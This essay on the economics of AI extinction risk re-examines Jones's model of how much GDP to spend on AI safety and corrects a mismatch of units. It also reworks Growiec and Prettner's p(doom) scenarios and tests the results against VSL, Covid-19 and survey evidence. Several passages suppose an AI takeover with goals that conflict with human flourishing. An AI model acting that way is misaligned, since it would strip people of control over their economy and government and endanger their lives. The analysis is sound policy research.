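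At the stated effectiveness, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Survival is worth 122 years of consumption, so removing 0.25 percentage points of risk is worth 0.25% of 122, or about 0.3 years. People would give up one year's consumption to get it, paying more than three times what it is worth. Smaller budgets do somewhat better because the first dollars are the most effective, but even the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety.

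The inconsistency comes from measuring income and the value of life over different lengths of time. Jones explains in a footnote that a period lasts T years, so a year's GDP corresponds to x = 1/T. With T = 10, an income of 1 is ten years of GDP. But the value of remaining life, 180, is a multiple of one year's consumption. Measured in ten-year units, it would be 18. The calculation therefore counts ten years of spending toward reducing the risk, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. This is equivalent to using a value of a statistical life of $100 million.

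The approximate formula has the same mismatch. Jones subtracts 20% from 60%, but the 20% is two years of GDP as a fraction of ten years' GDP, while the 60% is a fraction of one year's GDP. In years of GDP, willingness to pay is 0.6 and the term subtracted from it is 2, so the answer is negative and the best budget is zero.

The same check applies to the baseline total. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. That spending removes 0.33 percentage points of risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP.

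To make the units consistent while keeping the stated effectiveness, one divides the right side of the first-order condition by T:

exp(6.93s) = (6.93/10) × φδ0 × 122 × (1−s)²

With a 1% risk and no spending (s = 0), the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.42. As spending rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so they are never equal and the best budget is zero. With a larger risk, spending becomes worthwhile.

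| Initial extinction risk | Worthwhile spending each year for ten years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 2.4% | Begins to rise above zero |
| 2.6% | 1.0% of GDP |
| 3% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 23.2% |

Jones reports the last three percentages for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. If the period is ten years and the units are consistent, his results stay the same, but each applies to a risk ten times as large. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade would therefore still get about 16% of GDP or more.

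Only the variation in Jones's table that counts a future generation still justifies spending at a risk of 1% or less. In that case, the first dollar returns $1.55 and the best budget is 4.9% of GDP a year. In the next closest case, spending a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk, and the first dollar returns 98 cents. The finding that a purely selfish calculation is enough to justify spending therefore depends on the units, at least at the baseline risk and the stated effectiveness.

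The units also agree if income means one year's GDP throughout. Lashkari seems to read the baseline this way, since his slides give it as 0.16 × $86,000, or about $14,000 per person. On this reading, 15.8% is a single payment out of one year's income. The equations then balance unchanged, but safety spending must be ten times as effective as Jones says. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate 99.9% of the removable risk instead of 50%. If people spread the payments over ten years, a 1% risk would justify spending about 2% of GDP a year.

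Jones's descriptions support the first correction. He defines effectiveness, in both the paper and his slides, by what a full year's GDP would achieve, and he presents the results as shares of GDP to spend every year. But the 50% is an assumption not based on data, so a reader who thinks safety research is a much better investment could reasonably keep the ten-times-higher figure and conclude that spending about 2% of GDP is worthwhile.

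The same adjustment applies to the quick calculation. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, about $1,000 per person, which also follows from Lashkari's version of the rule. Spread over ten years, it would be about 0.18% a year.

The simulations use the same equation, with periods of 5 to 20 years. Consistent units would reduce spending in every run where it is positive, so the mean would fall and the share of runs with zero spending would rise. Finding out by how much would require rerunning the simulations.

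Treating GDP as equal to consumption makes a further, smaller difference. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of American consumption per person but about 110 years of GDP per person. Measuring the cost as a share of actual GDP raises the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from 2.4% to nearly 4%.

Neither Lashkari's comment on the paper nor the economist Judith Chevalier's, *Existential AI risk* (2025), mentions the mismatch of units. Chevalier writes that the core conclusion, that society should invest significantly to reduce the risk, "seems incontrovertible". This conclusion is weaker than the claim that society should spend 15.8% of GDP. In January 2026, Gilson reported the average from the simulations as slightly more than 8% of GDP.

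### What the money would buy

If the risk is about 1%, the case for spending depends mostly on how effective the spending is. This table uses consistent units and Jones's other baseline inputs, and varies only how quickly spending reduces the removable risk.

| Effectiveness relative to Jones's stated value | Removable risk eliminated by 1% of GDP a year for ten years | Worthwhile spending each year |
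|---|---|---|
| Same | 7% | 0 |
| 3 times | 19% | 1.0% of GDP |
| 10 times | 50% | 2.0% |
| 30 times | 88% | 1.2% |
| 100 times | 99.9% | 0.5% |

In this model, a selfish population facing a 1% risk, half of it removable, finds spending worthwhile once it is about 2.4 times as effective as stated. The worthwhile amount reaches 1% of GDP a year at about three times the stated effectiveness. It never rises much above 2%, because very effective measures remove most of the danger cheaply, so this population has no reason to spend 5% or 8%.

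Nobody has measured how effective AI safety spending is, and it isn't clear how anyone could, since an extinction that did not happen leaves no record. Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that would cost about 1.3% of one year's GDP and remove roughly a twentieth of the decade's risk of global catastrophe. With Jones's stated effectiveness, the same money would remove less than half a percent of the extinction risk from AI. Shulman and Thornley's assumption is about 12 times as optimistic in proportional terms, but it mostly concerns defences against pandemics, which may be easier to buy than a way to control advanced AI.

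Some of Jones's readers doubt that money can do much. The economist Joshua Gans wrote in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically. He thinks this won't happen, because AI is too valuable. If he is right that nothing else works, the main cost of safety is lost growth, which Jones's model leaves out. Jones ends his August 2025 slides by asking which strategies would be effective. He suggests slowing down to invest in safety research, or concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research.

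A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asks how much each dollar reduces the risk, and points out that many people working to reduce it accuse one another of making it worse. If some of them are right, part of the money could raise the risk. But in Jones's formula, more spending can only lower the risk.

Whether spending is worthwhile also depends on how other countries respond. Chevalier warns that if the United States reduces the risk through costly limits on AI development, other countries might act strategically in ways that increase it, especially those that badly need the economic benefits. American spending would then reduce the total risk by less than its direct effect. Research that any developer could adopt at little cost would be less prone to this problem, but Chevalier expects other countries to let whoever pays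 first fund it.

Jones also assumes a risk formula in which the first dollar spent is the most effective, so people can test whether to spend anything by looking at that dollar alone. But some safety measures may work only on a large scale. An international system for monitoring advanced chips, for example, might achieve very little until it covered nearly all of them. The first billion dollars would then fail the test even if the complete system was worth far more than it cost.

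### Choosing a budget under uncertainty

In each simulation run, Jones calculates the best spending for someone who knows all the inputs. The mean across runs is 8.1% of GDP, but this is not a recommended budget, because a government has to choose its budget before it knows the inputs. The best single budget under that uncertainty can differ greatly from the average of the best budgets in each run.

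Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 5%. With consistent units and the stated effectiveness, a government that knew which was true would spend nothing if the risk were zero and 8.3% of GDP if it were 5%, an average of about 4%. A government that didn't know would face an expected risk of 2.5%, but its best budget would be only 0.6% of GDP, because it would have to weigh the benefit of spending if the risk is 5% against the even chance that the money achieves nothing.

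Lashkari asks whether people might also dislike not knowing the probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. One standard way to model this is to judge each policy by the worst plausible set of probabilities. This approach supports a large safety budget only if there is good reason to think the budget would work. The worst forecasts put the risk very high, but the worst case could also be a high risk that money cannot reduce, and then spending only makes people poorer before the catastrophe.

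He also observes that information about the danger will arrive over time. In Jones's model, people choose their spending once for the whole period. In practice, a government could begin with a small programme, learn how large the risk is and which measures reduce it, and then expand or stop. Early spending may therefore be worth more than its direct reduction in risk, because it improves later decisions. But waiting for better information leaves fewer years of income to pay from and less time for research to succeed.

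### A break-even test

A simpler test avoids both the formula for the risk and the guess about ξ. It starts with a proposed budget and asks how far that budget would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost. For 1% of US GDP a year, the calculation has three steps:

1. One percent of $31 trillion is $310 billion a year, or $3.1 trillion over ten years. Divided among 340 million people, that is about $9,100 each.
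2. A $10 million life counts as about $6.8 million when the danger is ten years away.
3. Dividing $9,100 by $6.8 million gives 0.13%.

The programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.13 percentage points, or 1 in 750. This threshold would be 0.08 points if GDP equalled consumption, as in Jones's model. The next table repeats the calculation for other budgets and for the Department of Transportation's current value of life, reduced in the same way for the ten-year delay.

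| Budget each year for ten years | Cut in risk needed, $10 million VSL | Cut in risk needed, $14.2 million VSL |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.004 points | 0.003 points |
| $100 billion | 0.04 points | 0.03 points |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | 0.13 points | 0.09 points |
| $1.55 trillion (5% of GDP) | 0.73 points | 0.51 points |

The last row includes the correction for diminishing returns at γ = 2; in the other rows, the correction is too small to matter. The $100 billion row matches a figure Jones has used in talks. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls that amount, a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify. Spending that much every year for ten years would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 2,300 to be worthwhile.

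Whether a programme that spends 1% of GDP could plausibly remove enough risk to justify its cost depends partly on the initial risk. If that risk is 1%, the programme must remove about an eighth of it, or a quarter of the half that spending can remove. At the effectiveness Jones states, it would remove 0.03 percentage points, a quarter of what is needed. If spending is ten times as effective, it would remove 0.25 points, and the benefits would be worth almost twice the cost. If the initial risk is 10%, the programme needs to remove only about 1/75 of it, and even the stated effectiveness is enough. But someone who thinks the risk over the next decade is below 0.13% should reject the programme, because at this value of life even eliminating the risk would be worth less to Americans than the $3.1 trillion cost.

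The threshold includes only American lives and American money. Chevalier suggests extending Jones's model so that each government spends on behalf of its own citizens in proportion to its GDP. If the value of life is the same multiple of income everywhere, each country that spends 1% of its GDP faces the same threshold of 0.13 points. Together they would have several times as much money to reach it.

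A budget that passes the test is better than spending nothing, but a smaller budget may be better still. Suppose the first $100 billion a year would lower the risk by 0.12 points, and another $210 billion would lower it by a further 0.02. The full $310 billion passes, since it removes 0.14 points and needs to remove 0.13. But the additional $210 billion would have to remove 0.09 points to justify its cost, so the country should spend only the first $100 billion.

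## Testing the result against the value of being alive

All the estimates so far depend on v, the value of a year of life, which economists set to match the VSL. An analyst who uses a different VSL, or sets the intercept ū another way, can get a very different answer from the same risk and curvature.

### How willingness to pay moves with v

Raising the intercept by one unit raises v by one. The table shows what share of consumption a person would give up for the rest of her life, assuming no growth from AI. A v of 2 is close to the $100,000 that health economists often use for a healthy year. The values 4.5 and 6 come from official VSLs, and *The Economics of p(doom)* implies 10.8.

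| Value of a year, v | In dollars | 1% risk, γ = 1 | 10% risk, γ = 1 | 1% risk, γ = 2 | 10% risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $112,000 | 2.0% | 18% | 2.0% | 17% |
| 4.5 | $252,000 | 4.4% | 36% | 4.3% | 31% |
| 6 | $336,000 | 5.8% | 45% | 5.7% | 37.5% |
| 10.8 | $605,000 | 10.2% | 66% | 9.7% | 52% |

For a 1% risk, willingness to pay is almost proportional to v, because the payment is small and each dollar she gives up reduces her utility by about the same amount. With logarithmic utility, doubling v from 6 to 12 raises the payment from 5.8% to 11.3% of her consumption. For a 10% risk, the same doubling raises it from 45% to only 70%. Someone who has already given up 45% of her consumption values the next dollar about 80% more than she valued the first, so doubling v less than doubles the amount she will pay.

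The formulas contain the risk, δ, and the value of a year, v, only as the product δv. A 20% error in v therefore has the same effect as a 20% error in δ, although forecasts of the risk vary far more widely than estimates of v.

The formulas also work in reverse, which gives a quick test of any published estimate. If someone claims that people would give up a share λ of their consumption for life to remove a risk δ, the claim implies:

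v = −ln(1−λ)/δ when γ = 1

v = λ/((1−λ)δ) when γ = 2

If people would give up half their consumption to remove a 1% risk, then v must be 69 with logarithmic utility or 100 at γ = 2. A year of life would be worth about $4 million or more, and the VSL would exceed $150 million, while wage studies put it nearer $10 million. Either the estimate of willingness to pay is wrong or it includes the value of something besides the lives people now expect, such as faster growth, longer lives or future generations.

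### Why worthwhile spending can drop to zero

Jones tests the value of life by repeating the baseline calculation with a VSL of $5 million and of $15 million. The paper's results are:

| VSL | Share of GDP spent each year | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| $10 million (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |

The $5 million case gives the same 8.3% as halving the initial risk, because the model multiplies the risk by the value of life. Tripling the VSL multiplies spending by about 2.4. These published figures include the mismatch of units described earlier. With consistent units, they apply to an initial risk of 10% instead of 1%.

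Over this range, the value of life changes only the size of the budget. At a low enough value, the best budget is zero because the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. People would still pay something for safety at that point, since willingness to pay falls smoothly with v and reaches zero only when a year of life is worth nothing.

In Jones's equations as published, a 1% risk justifies spending only if the VSL exceeds about $2.4 million. With consistent units, that threshold is about $24 million. The first dollar then buys 42 cents' worth of safety at a VSL of $10 million, and 60 cents' worth at the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million. Both values lead to a budget of zero, although the higher one raises willingness to pay by two-fifths. A VSL of $30 million would justify spending 2.7% of GDP a year.

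If the initial risk is 10%, the threshold with consistent units falls to $2.4 million, well below any official American figure for the value of life. Choosing a value of $5 million or $15 million then affects how much to spend, but not whether to spend. The choice therefore needs the most care when the risk is near 1% and the money is only moderately effective.

### The scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)*

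Growiec and Prettner estimate far larger payments than Jones does, and much of the difference comes from the intercept. The figures here are from the April 2026 version of their paper.

They study transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people do. Their scenarios depend on four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions in the economy and government (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that goals which were good at first later go wrong and cannot be corrected (p₄). The third possibility brings extinction at once and the fourth brings it later. The total probability is:

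p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 19%. The best outcome is a takeover by AI whose goals are good and stay good. Growiec and Prettner call it "cornucopia" because they expect rapid growth only if people no longer slow down decisions. In their baseline, consumption then grows by 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without a takeover.

They measure willingness to pay by comparing cornucopia with a future that carries a risk of extinction. They look for the factor by which consumption in cornucopia would have to shrink, in every year, to make it no better than the risky future. Economists call this factor the equivalent variation, EV. With logarithmic utility it is:

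EV = exp(−ρ × (W_safe − W_risky))

Here W is total discounted utility and ρ is the discount rate. The payment is the remaining share of consumption, 1 − EV. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, EV is 0.125, so a planner acting for everyone would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever.

Fast growth makes a payment of 87.5% of consumption less severe than it sounds. After seven years of 30% growth, the remaining 12.5% is as much as people consume today. Without growth, the same model gives a payment of 66%.

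The discount rate matters more when the danger is distant. At a 3% discount rate, the planner would pay 92% of consumption to avoid certain extinction in 100 years, which for the United States is $17.3 trillion a year, or 64% of GDP. At a 5% discount rate and 5% growth, the payment is 11% of consumption, because the planner gives little weight to anything a century away.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that rises with consumption, and find that the planner would pay almost everything to avoid it. In their baseline, this risk starts at about 0.9% a year and adds up to a 55% chance of extinction within 50 years, although they describe it as close to zero at the start. They set the risk at the level where the planner is indifferent between building the AI and doing without it. The payment to remove the risk therefore equals what the planner would pay for the extra growth, and the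 intercept cancels out.

### Payments before a takeover is certain

These payments apply at the moment of a takeover, when p₁ and p₂ no longer matter. This affects how to read the paper's claim that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even if the risk is below 0.01%, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimates.

To represent that estimate, Growiec and Prettner set p₁ at 50% and the other three probabilities at 1%. They say the split is their own illustration and should not be attributed to LeCun. The total risk is then about 0.01%, mostly because a takeover is unlikely. But the payment of at least 10% applies only once a takeover has happened, when the risk is about 2%.

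With logarithmic utility, a planner who must decide before knowing whether a takeover will occur can adjust the payment by multiplying ρ × (W_safe − W_risky) by p₁p₂. The next table applies this adjustment at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, assuming that any takeover happens now.

| Illustrative split | p₁p₂ | Total risk | Payment once a takeover has happened | Payment before anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
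| Matched to Elon Musk's estimate | 80% | 15% | 93.9% | 89% |
| Matched to "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 2% | 0.38% | 93.9% | 5.4% |
| Matched to LeCun's estimate | 0.5% | 0.01% | 25% | 0.14% |

The first two rows have the same payment after a takeover because they use the same p₃ and p₄, although their total risks differ by a factor of 40. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.01% would pay about a seventh of 1% of consumption, which could still be a large sum but is far below 10%.

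### Where utility reaches zero

Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, not at a level that matches the VSL. Their function is:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

Here C = 1 is the subsistence minimum, so consumption today, C₀, is a multiple of it and determines how good life is:

v = (C₀^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1)

When γ = 1, v is the natural logarithm of C₀. The paper describes C₀ only as today's consumption level, but its value can be calculated from the results. For the 10% risk, −ln(0.125) is about 2.08, and dividing by the risk gives 20.8. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, growth accounts for 10 of this, leaving a v of 10.8. Without rounding, C₀ is about 47,000. The results for other growth and discount rates give the same number.

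Taken literally, the figure means that people today consume 47,000 times what they need to survive. It looks like American consumption per person in dollars, which would put the subsistence minimum at one dollar a year. This hardly matters with logarithmic utility, where a large error in C₀ causes only a small error in v, but at higher curvatures the error in v is enormous.

| Curvature γ | v if C₀ = 47,000 | Implied VSL over 40 years | v if subsistence is $1,000 a year |
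|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | $24 million | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 430 | Almost $1 billion | 13 |
| 2 | 47,000 | $105 billion | 55 |

At γ = 1.5, the model implies that avoiding a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth about $96,000, roughly 100 times the extra pay American workers get for accepting such a risk. At γ = 2, the linear figure is more than $10 million.

A more realistic minimum does not solve the problem at high curvature. The last column uses a subsistence level of $1,000 and American consumption of $56,000. Logarithmic utility then gives a v of 4, just below the official range, but γ = 2 still gives 55. To get a v of 6 at γ = 2, utility must be zero at a seventh of American consumption, or about $8,000 a year. An analyst who chooses any two of the curvature, the point of zero utility and the VSL therefore also determines the third.

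### What remains when v comes from the VSL

The main logarithmic results change little when v is 6 instead of 10.8. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate:

| Risk avoided | Published payment | Payment with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction at once | 87.5% | 80% |
| Certain extinction in 100 years | 92% | 90% |
| 10% at once, then 10% after 50 years | 93.9% | 89% |
| 1% at once, then 1% after 50 years | 25% | 20% |

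With v = 4.5, the first payment would be 77%. Lowering v barely changes the published payments because so much of the future's value comes from growth. In the 100-year case, consumption would be about ten trillion times today's level by the time of extinction, so the initial value of life makes little difference. Removing growth changes the first payment much more than lowering v does. With v = 6 and no growth, the planner would pay 45%.

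The lowest published payments fall further. With 5% growth and a 5% discount rate, avoiding an immediate 10% risk is worth 69% of consumption in the paper and 50% with v = 6. For the risks in the last row, the minimum across all the paper's growth and discount rates falls from 10% to about 7.5%.

The results for γ above 1 change far more. Growiec and Prettner write that the planner would then give up almost all consumption, so they present their logarithmic figures as a lower bound. The table below applies their normalisation to an immediate risk and compares it with a v of 6, again with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

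| Curvature γ | 1% risk, C₀ = 47,000 | 1% risk, v = 6 | 10% risk, C₀ = 47,000 | 10% risk, v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 15% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 34% | 99.99% | 91% |
| 2 | 99.98% | 43% | Over 99.99% | 88% |

For a 10% risk, the planner still gives up most of future consumption at any of these curvatures. For a 1% risk, the claim that the planner would give up almost all consumption no longer holds. It fails most clearly for tiny risks. At γ = 2 and C₀ = 47,000, the planner would give up 84% of future consumption to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000. With v = 6, the planner would give up less than 0.1%.

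Logarithmic utility still gives the lowest payment in the columns for v = 6, but only because of growth. Without growth, it gives the highest.

The paper's conclusion about whether to build such AI at all also depends on the normalisation. At γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% in return for 30% growth. With v = 6, the limit is about 16%, and at γ = 2 it is about 8%. In their calculation, if extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner would need at least 196 years of growth first, but only 63 years with v = 6. A planner who values life as American workers do would pay a lot for safety but would not require AI to be almost perfectly safe.

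### New estimates of the value of a year of life

A v of 4.5 to 6 could be too low. Viscusi's new estimates from American labour market data put the value of a year of life at $600,000 to $800,000, using a 3% interest rate, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). Dividing by consumption of $56,000 gives a v of 10.7 to 14.3, about twice the official range.

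| Payment for life | v = 6 | $600,000 a year | $800,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, γ = 1 | 5.8% | 10% | 13% |
| 1% risk, γ = 2 | 5.7% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 10% risk, γ = 1 | 45% | 66% | 76% |
| 10% risk, γ = 2 | 37.5% | 52% | 59% |

Much of the increase comes from discounting. At 3% a year, 40 years count as about 23, so a VSL of $10 million makes each year worth $433,000 instead of $250,000, and v rises from 4.5 to 7.7. At the same rate, the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million is equivalent to $614,000 a year. Viscusi's lower figure therefore matches the current official VSL, and only the upper part of his range is higher.

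Viscusi stresses in his abstract how much the discount rate matters. The value of a year is substantially lower without discounting, and it more than doubles at a 10% rate. This is consistent with simple arithmetic, since 40 years discounted at 10% count as fewer than 10. He also gets higher values when he estimates the value of a year directly than when he divides up a VSL, and somewhat lower ones when he adjusts the fatality rates for age.

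Discounting raises the lifetime payment because a person who discounts the future cares less about the money she will give up in old age. She agrees to give up a larger share for life, but this doesn't mean she values her survival more today. An analyst should therefore use the same discount rate for v as elsewhere in the calculation. Multiplying $800,000 by 40 undiscounted years would give a VSL of $32 million, but Viscusi's figures imply about $14 million to $18.5 million at a 3% discount rate.

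For payments over a few years, the VSL matters more than the value of a single year. At γ = 2, raising the VSL from $10 million to Viscusi's estimates of between $14 million and $18.5 million increases the payment for a 1% risk over ten years from 15.3% of consumption to between 20% and 25%. In the model of worthwhile spending with consistent units, the first dollar would still return at most 78 cents at a 1% risk and Jones's stated effectiveness, so the higher VSL alone does not justify spending in that case.

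These figures also make Growiec and Prettner's logarithmic results look more reasonable. Their v of 10.8 is almost exactly Viscusi's lower figure, and they use the same 3% discount rate. Using his upper figure would raise the payment to avoid an immediate 10% risk from 87.5% to 91% of consumption. The agreement appears to be a coincidence, since their intercept doesn't come from data on risk. The two also don't agree at the higher curvatures.

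### Richer futures

The model relies on curvature to extend the value of life from the average American today to much richer people in the future and to much poorer people now.

Recent work casts doubt on the upward extension. In *When GDP Misleads* (2026), Trammell and Jones infer how good life has become from changes in the VSL. In their model, the VSL equals the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of an extra dollar. Lifetime utility therefore grows at the growth rate of the VSL plus the rate at which the utility of an extra dollar changes. They infer this second rate from the gap between people's discount rate and the interest rate.

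By this measure, lifetime utility in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas a fixed utility function of the usual kind implies only about a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised the upper limit on utility. They give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth, because the medicine he needed did not yet exist.

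If AI also brings new goods, the intercept will rise, and at γ = 2 the future could be worth more than the fixed limit allows. Suppose new goods doubled the utility of every year after the danger had passed. With v = 6, 30% growth after the danger and a 3% discount rate, the planner would pay 28% of consumption for ten years to remove a 1% risk, compared with 16.5% without the new goods.

The historical estimate is sensitive to the interest rate, however. Trammell and Jones report that if the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Their result is a reason to treat the upper limit on utility as uncertain, but it doesn't provide an alternative limit.

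### Poorer countries

With an American v of 6, a person who consumes a share c of the American average has:

v = 6 + ln(c) when γ = 1

v = 7c − 1 when γ = 2

For a person at a fifth of American consumption, about $11,000 a year, v is 4.4 with logarithmic utility but 0.4 at γ = 2. To remove a 1% risk, that person would give up 4.3% of their consumption with logarithmic utility and 0.4% at γ = 2. For Americans, the two utility functions give almost identical answers.

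*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check these numbers. It estimates VSLs for 182 member states of the World Health Organization, starting from an American VSL of $13.4 million, or 156 times income per person. The main estimates assume that the VSL is 156 times income per person in every country. The world average is $3.76 million. All figures from the paper are in international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

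The next table uses the average incomes implied by their estimates as a stand-in for consumption. It shows how much people would keep paying for the rest of their lives to remove a 1% risk.

| Group | Income relative to the US | v, γ = 1 | v, γ = 2 | Payment, γ = 1 | Payment, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| High-income countries | 77% | 5.7 | 4.4 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
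| Upper-middle-income countries | 28% | 4.7 | 1.0 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 12% | 3.8 | −0.2 | 3.8% | None |
| Low-income countries | 3% | 2.4 | −0.8 | 2.4% | None |

The function was fitted to the average American and fails at low incomes, so its negative values there don't mean that poor people would refuse to pay for safety.

The evidence on income and the VSL also favours the logarithmic column. For middle-income countries, Pega and colleagues test an elasticity of 1.2, so a 10% lower income reduces the VSL by about 12%. At a fifth of American income, this lowers v from 6 to about 4.3, almost the same as under logarithmic utility. Their elasticity for low-income countries, 1.5, would lower it to 2.7. Lowering v to 0.4, as γ = 2 does, requires an elasticity of about 2.7, far above the range of 0.7 to 1.5 that Trammell and Jones take from reviews of the research.

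The evidence from poorer countries is thin. Pega and colleagues found only 17 studies for low- and lower-middle-income countries, with about 22,000 participants in 13 countries. The higher elasticities are based partly on expert judgement. For low-income countries, raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 cuts the estimate of what people would pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk from 1.56% of annual income to 0.27%.

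A world estimate therefore depends on the curvature of utility even when the risk is only 1%. At the world's average income, 28% of the American level, people would give up 4.6% of their consumption to remove that risk if utility is logarithmic and about 1% if γ = 2. An analyst who wants to keep γ = 2 can avoid the worst errors by fitting a separate intercept to each country's VSL. If the VSL is proportional to income, v is then 6 in every country, and people would give up just under 6% of their consumption to remove the same risk.

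Raising the intercept for poorer countries works for estimating what each country would pay, but not for adding up welfare across countries. At a fifth of American consumption and γ = 2, a v of 6 requires an intercept of 35 instead of 7. Taken literally, the higher intercept would mean that being alive gives a poorer person five times as much utility as it gives an American, and nothing in the data on wages or risk supports that comparison.

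## Comparing the estimates with what people and governments pay

All the estimates so far come from models fitted to small risks. One outside check is what people and governments have actually given up to avoid larger risks. The closest recent case is Covid-19, which Jones uses to open his 2025 paper.

### What Americans gave up during Covid-19

Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States. Jones puts the mortality rate at around 0.3%, although 1.3 million deaths among some 330 million people is closer to 0.4%. The country also lost nearly 4% of GDP, which Jones says it effectively "spent" to address the risk. He notes that many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

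The loss is better evidence about preferences if people chose it than if governments imposed it. Jones attributes it to people limiting their own activity, whereas Gilson attributes it to lockdowns and other public health measures. Most of the loss was probably voluntary. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), which Jones cites, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. However, visits are not the same as GDP, and some people stayed away because they had lost their income.

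Jones calls the comparison suggestive but does not want to dwell on it, because the pandemic was fairly short and he sees little reason to think 4% of GDP was the right amount to give up.

Another difficulty is that 0.3% is the risk that remained after people had taken precautions. The lost GDP should be compared with the deaths that the precautions prevented, and nobody knows how many there were. At today's incomes, 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person. If the precautions prevented as many deaths as occurred, Americans paid about $1.1 million for each death avoided. If 0.81% of the population would have died without precautions, as Imperial College projected, they paid about $700,000. Both figures are far below $3.6 million, which is the value of the 14.5 years that a typical victim lost, at $250,000 a year.

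Americans may still have valued their lives at the official figures or more. Someone who pays $3 for a thing worth $10 to her has shown only that it is worth at least $3 to her. The 4% is therefore compatible with Hall, Jones and Klenow's much higher estimate of willingness to pay, but it doesn't confirm it. GDP also omits much of what people gave up, such as time with friends and months of schooling.

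The Covid-19 price can still serve as a cautious benchmark for AI. A victim of extinction would lose about 40 years of life, 2.8 times the 14.5 years lost by a typical victim of the pandemic. If Americans gave up 4% of one year's GDP to remove a 0.3% risk of dying from Covid-19, the same price per year of life implies paying 11% of a year's GDP to remove a 0.3% risk of extinction, or 1.1% a year for ten years. That is close to Jones's headline figure, but it applies only to a programme that removes 0.3 percentage points of risk, more than twice the reduction needed for the same budget to break even.

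### What people say they would pay

A survey could test the model more directly. A researcher might tell one group of people that AI has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone and another group that the chance is 2%, then ask each group what share of their income they would give up for ten years to remove the risk. With a curvature of 2 and a $10 million VSL, the answers should average about 8% and 26%. If both groups gave the same answer, the amounts would reveal little about how much they value the protection.

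There is little direct evidence of this kind for extinction, and research on other threats gives reason to doubt that people's answers would pass the test. In the 1993 study *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, people stated what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health or the environment. Across 16 issues, the average amounts closely followed other measures of attitude, including ratings of each threat's importance. This suggests that people answer such questions by expressing concern in dollars. Someone extremely concerned about extinction might name the same large sum for a 0.5% risk as for a 2% risk. Respondents also offered somewhat more when the cause was human than when it was natural. The public might therefore pay slightly more to prevent an AI disaster than an equally deadly asteroid impact.

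Pollsters ask about AI policy more often than about what people would pay to reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that Americans prefer strong, independent oversight of the most advanced systems. Respondents can favor oversight without paying anything, so their answers don't show whether they would give up $100 or $10,000 for it.

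Extinction also seems to be a poor subject for winning public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. The results measure engagement, and some respondents may simply not believe the threat. But they imply that a government could raise money for AI safety more easily by talking about smaller harms, even though the economists' model gives extinction far more weight.

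Strong public support does not guarantee much spending either. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of American adults said monitoring asteroids that might hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said NASA should not do it. According to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), Matheny calculated in 2007 that standard values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity expected to die out within a generation. The European Space Agency's Hera mission, one of the larger efforts in the field, cost about $398 million over several years. Matheny's lower figure would pay for about 40 such missions every year.

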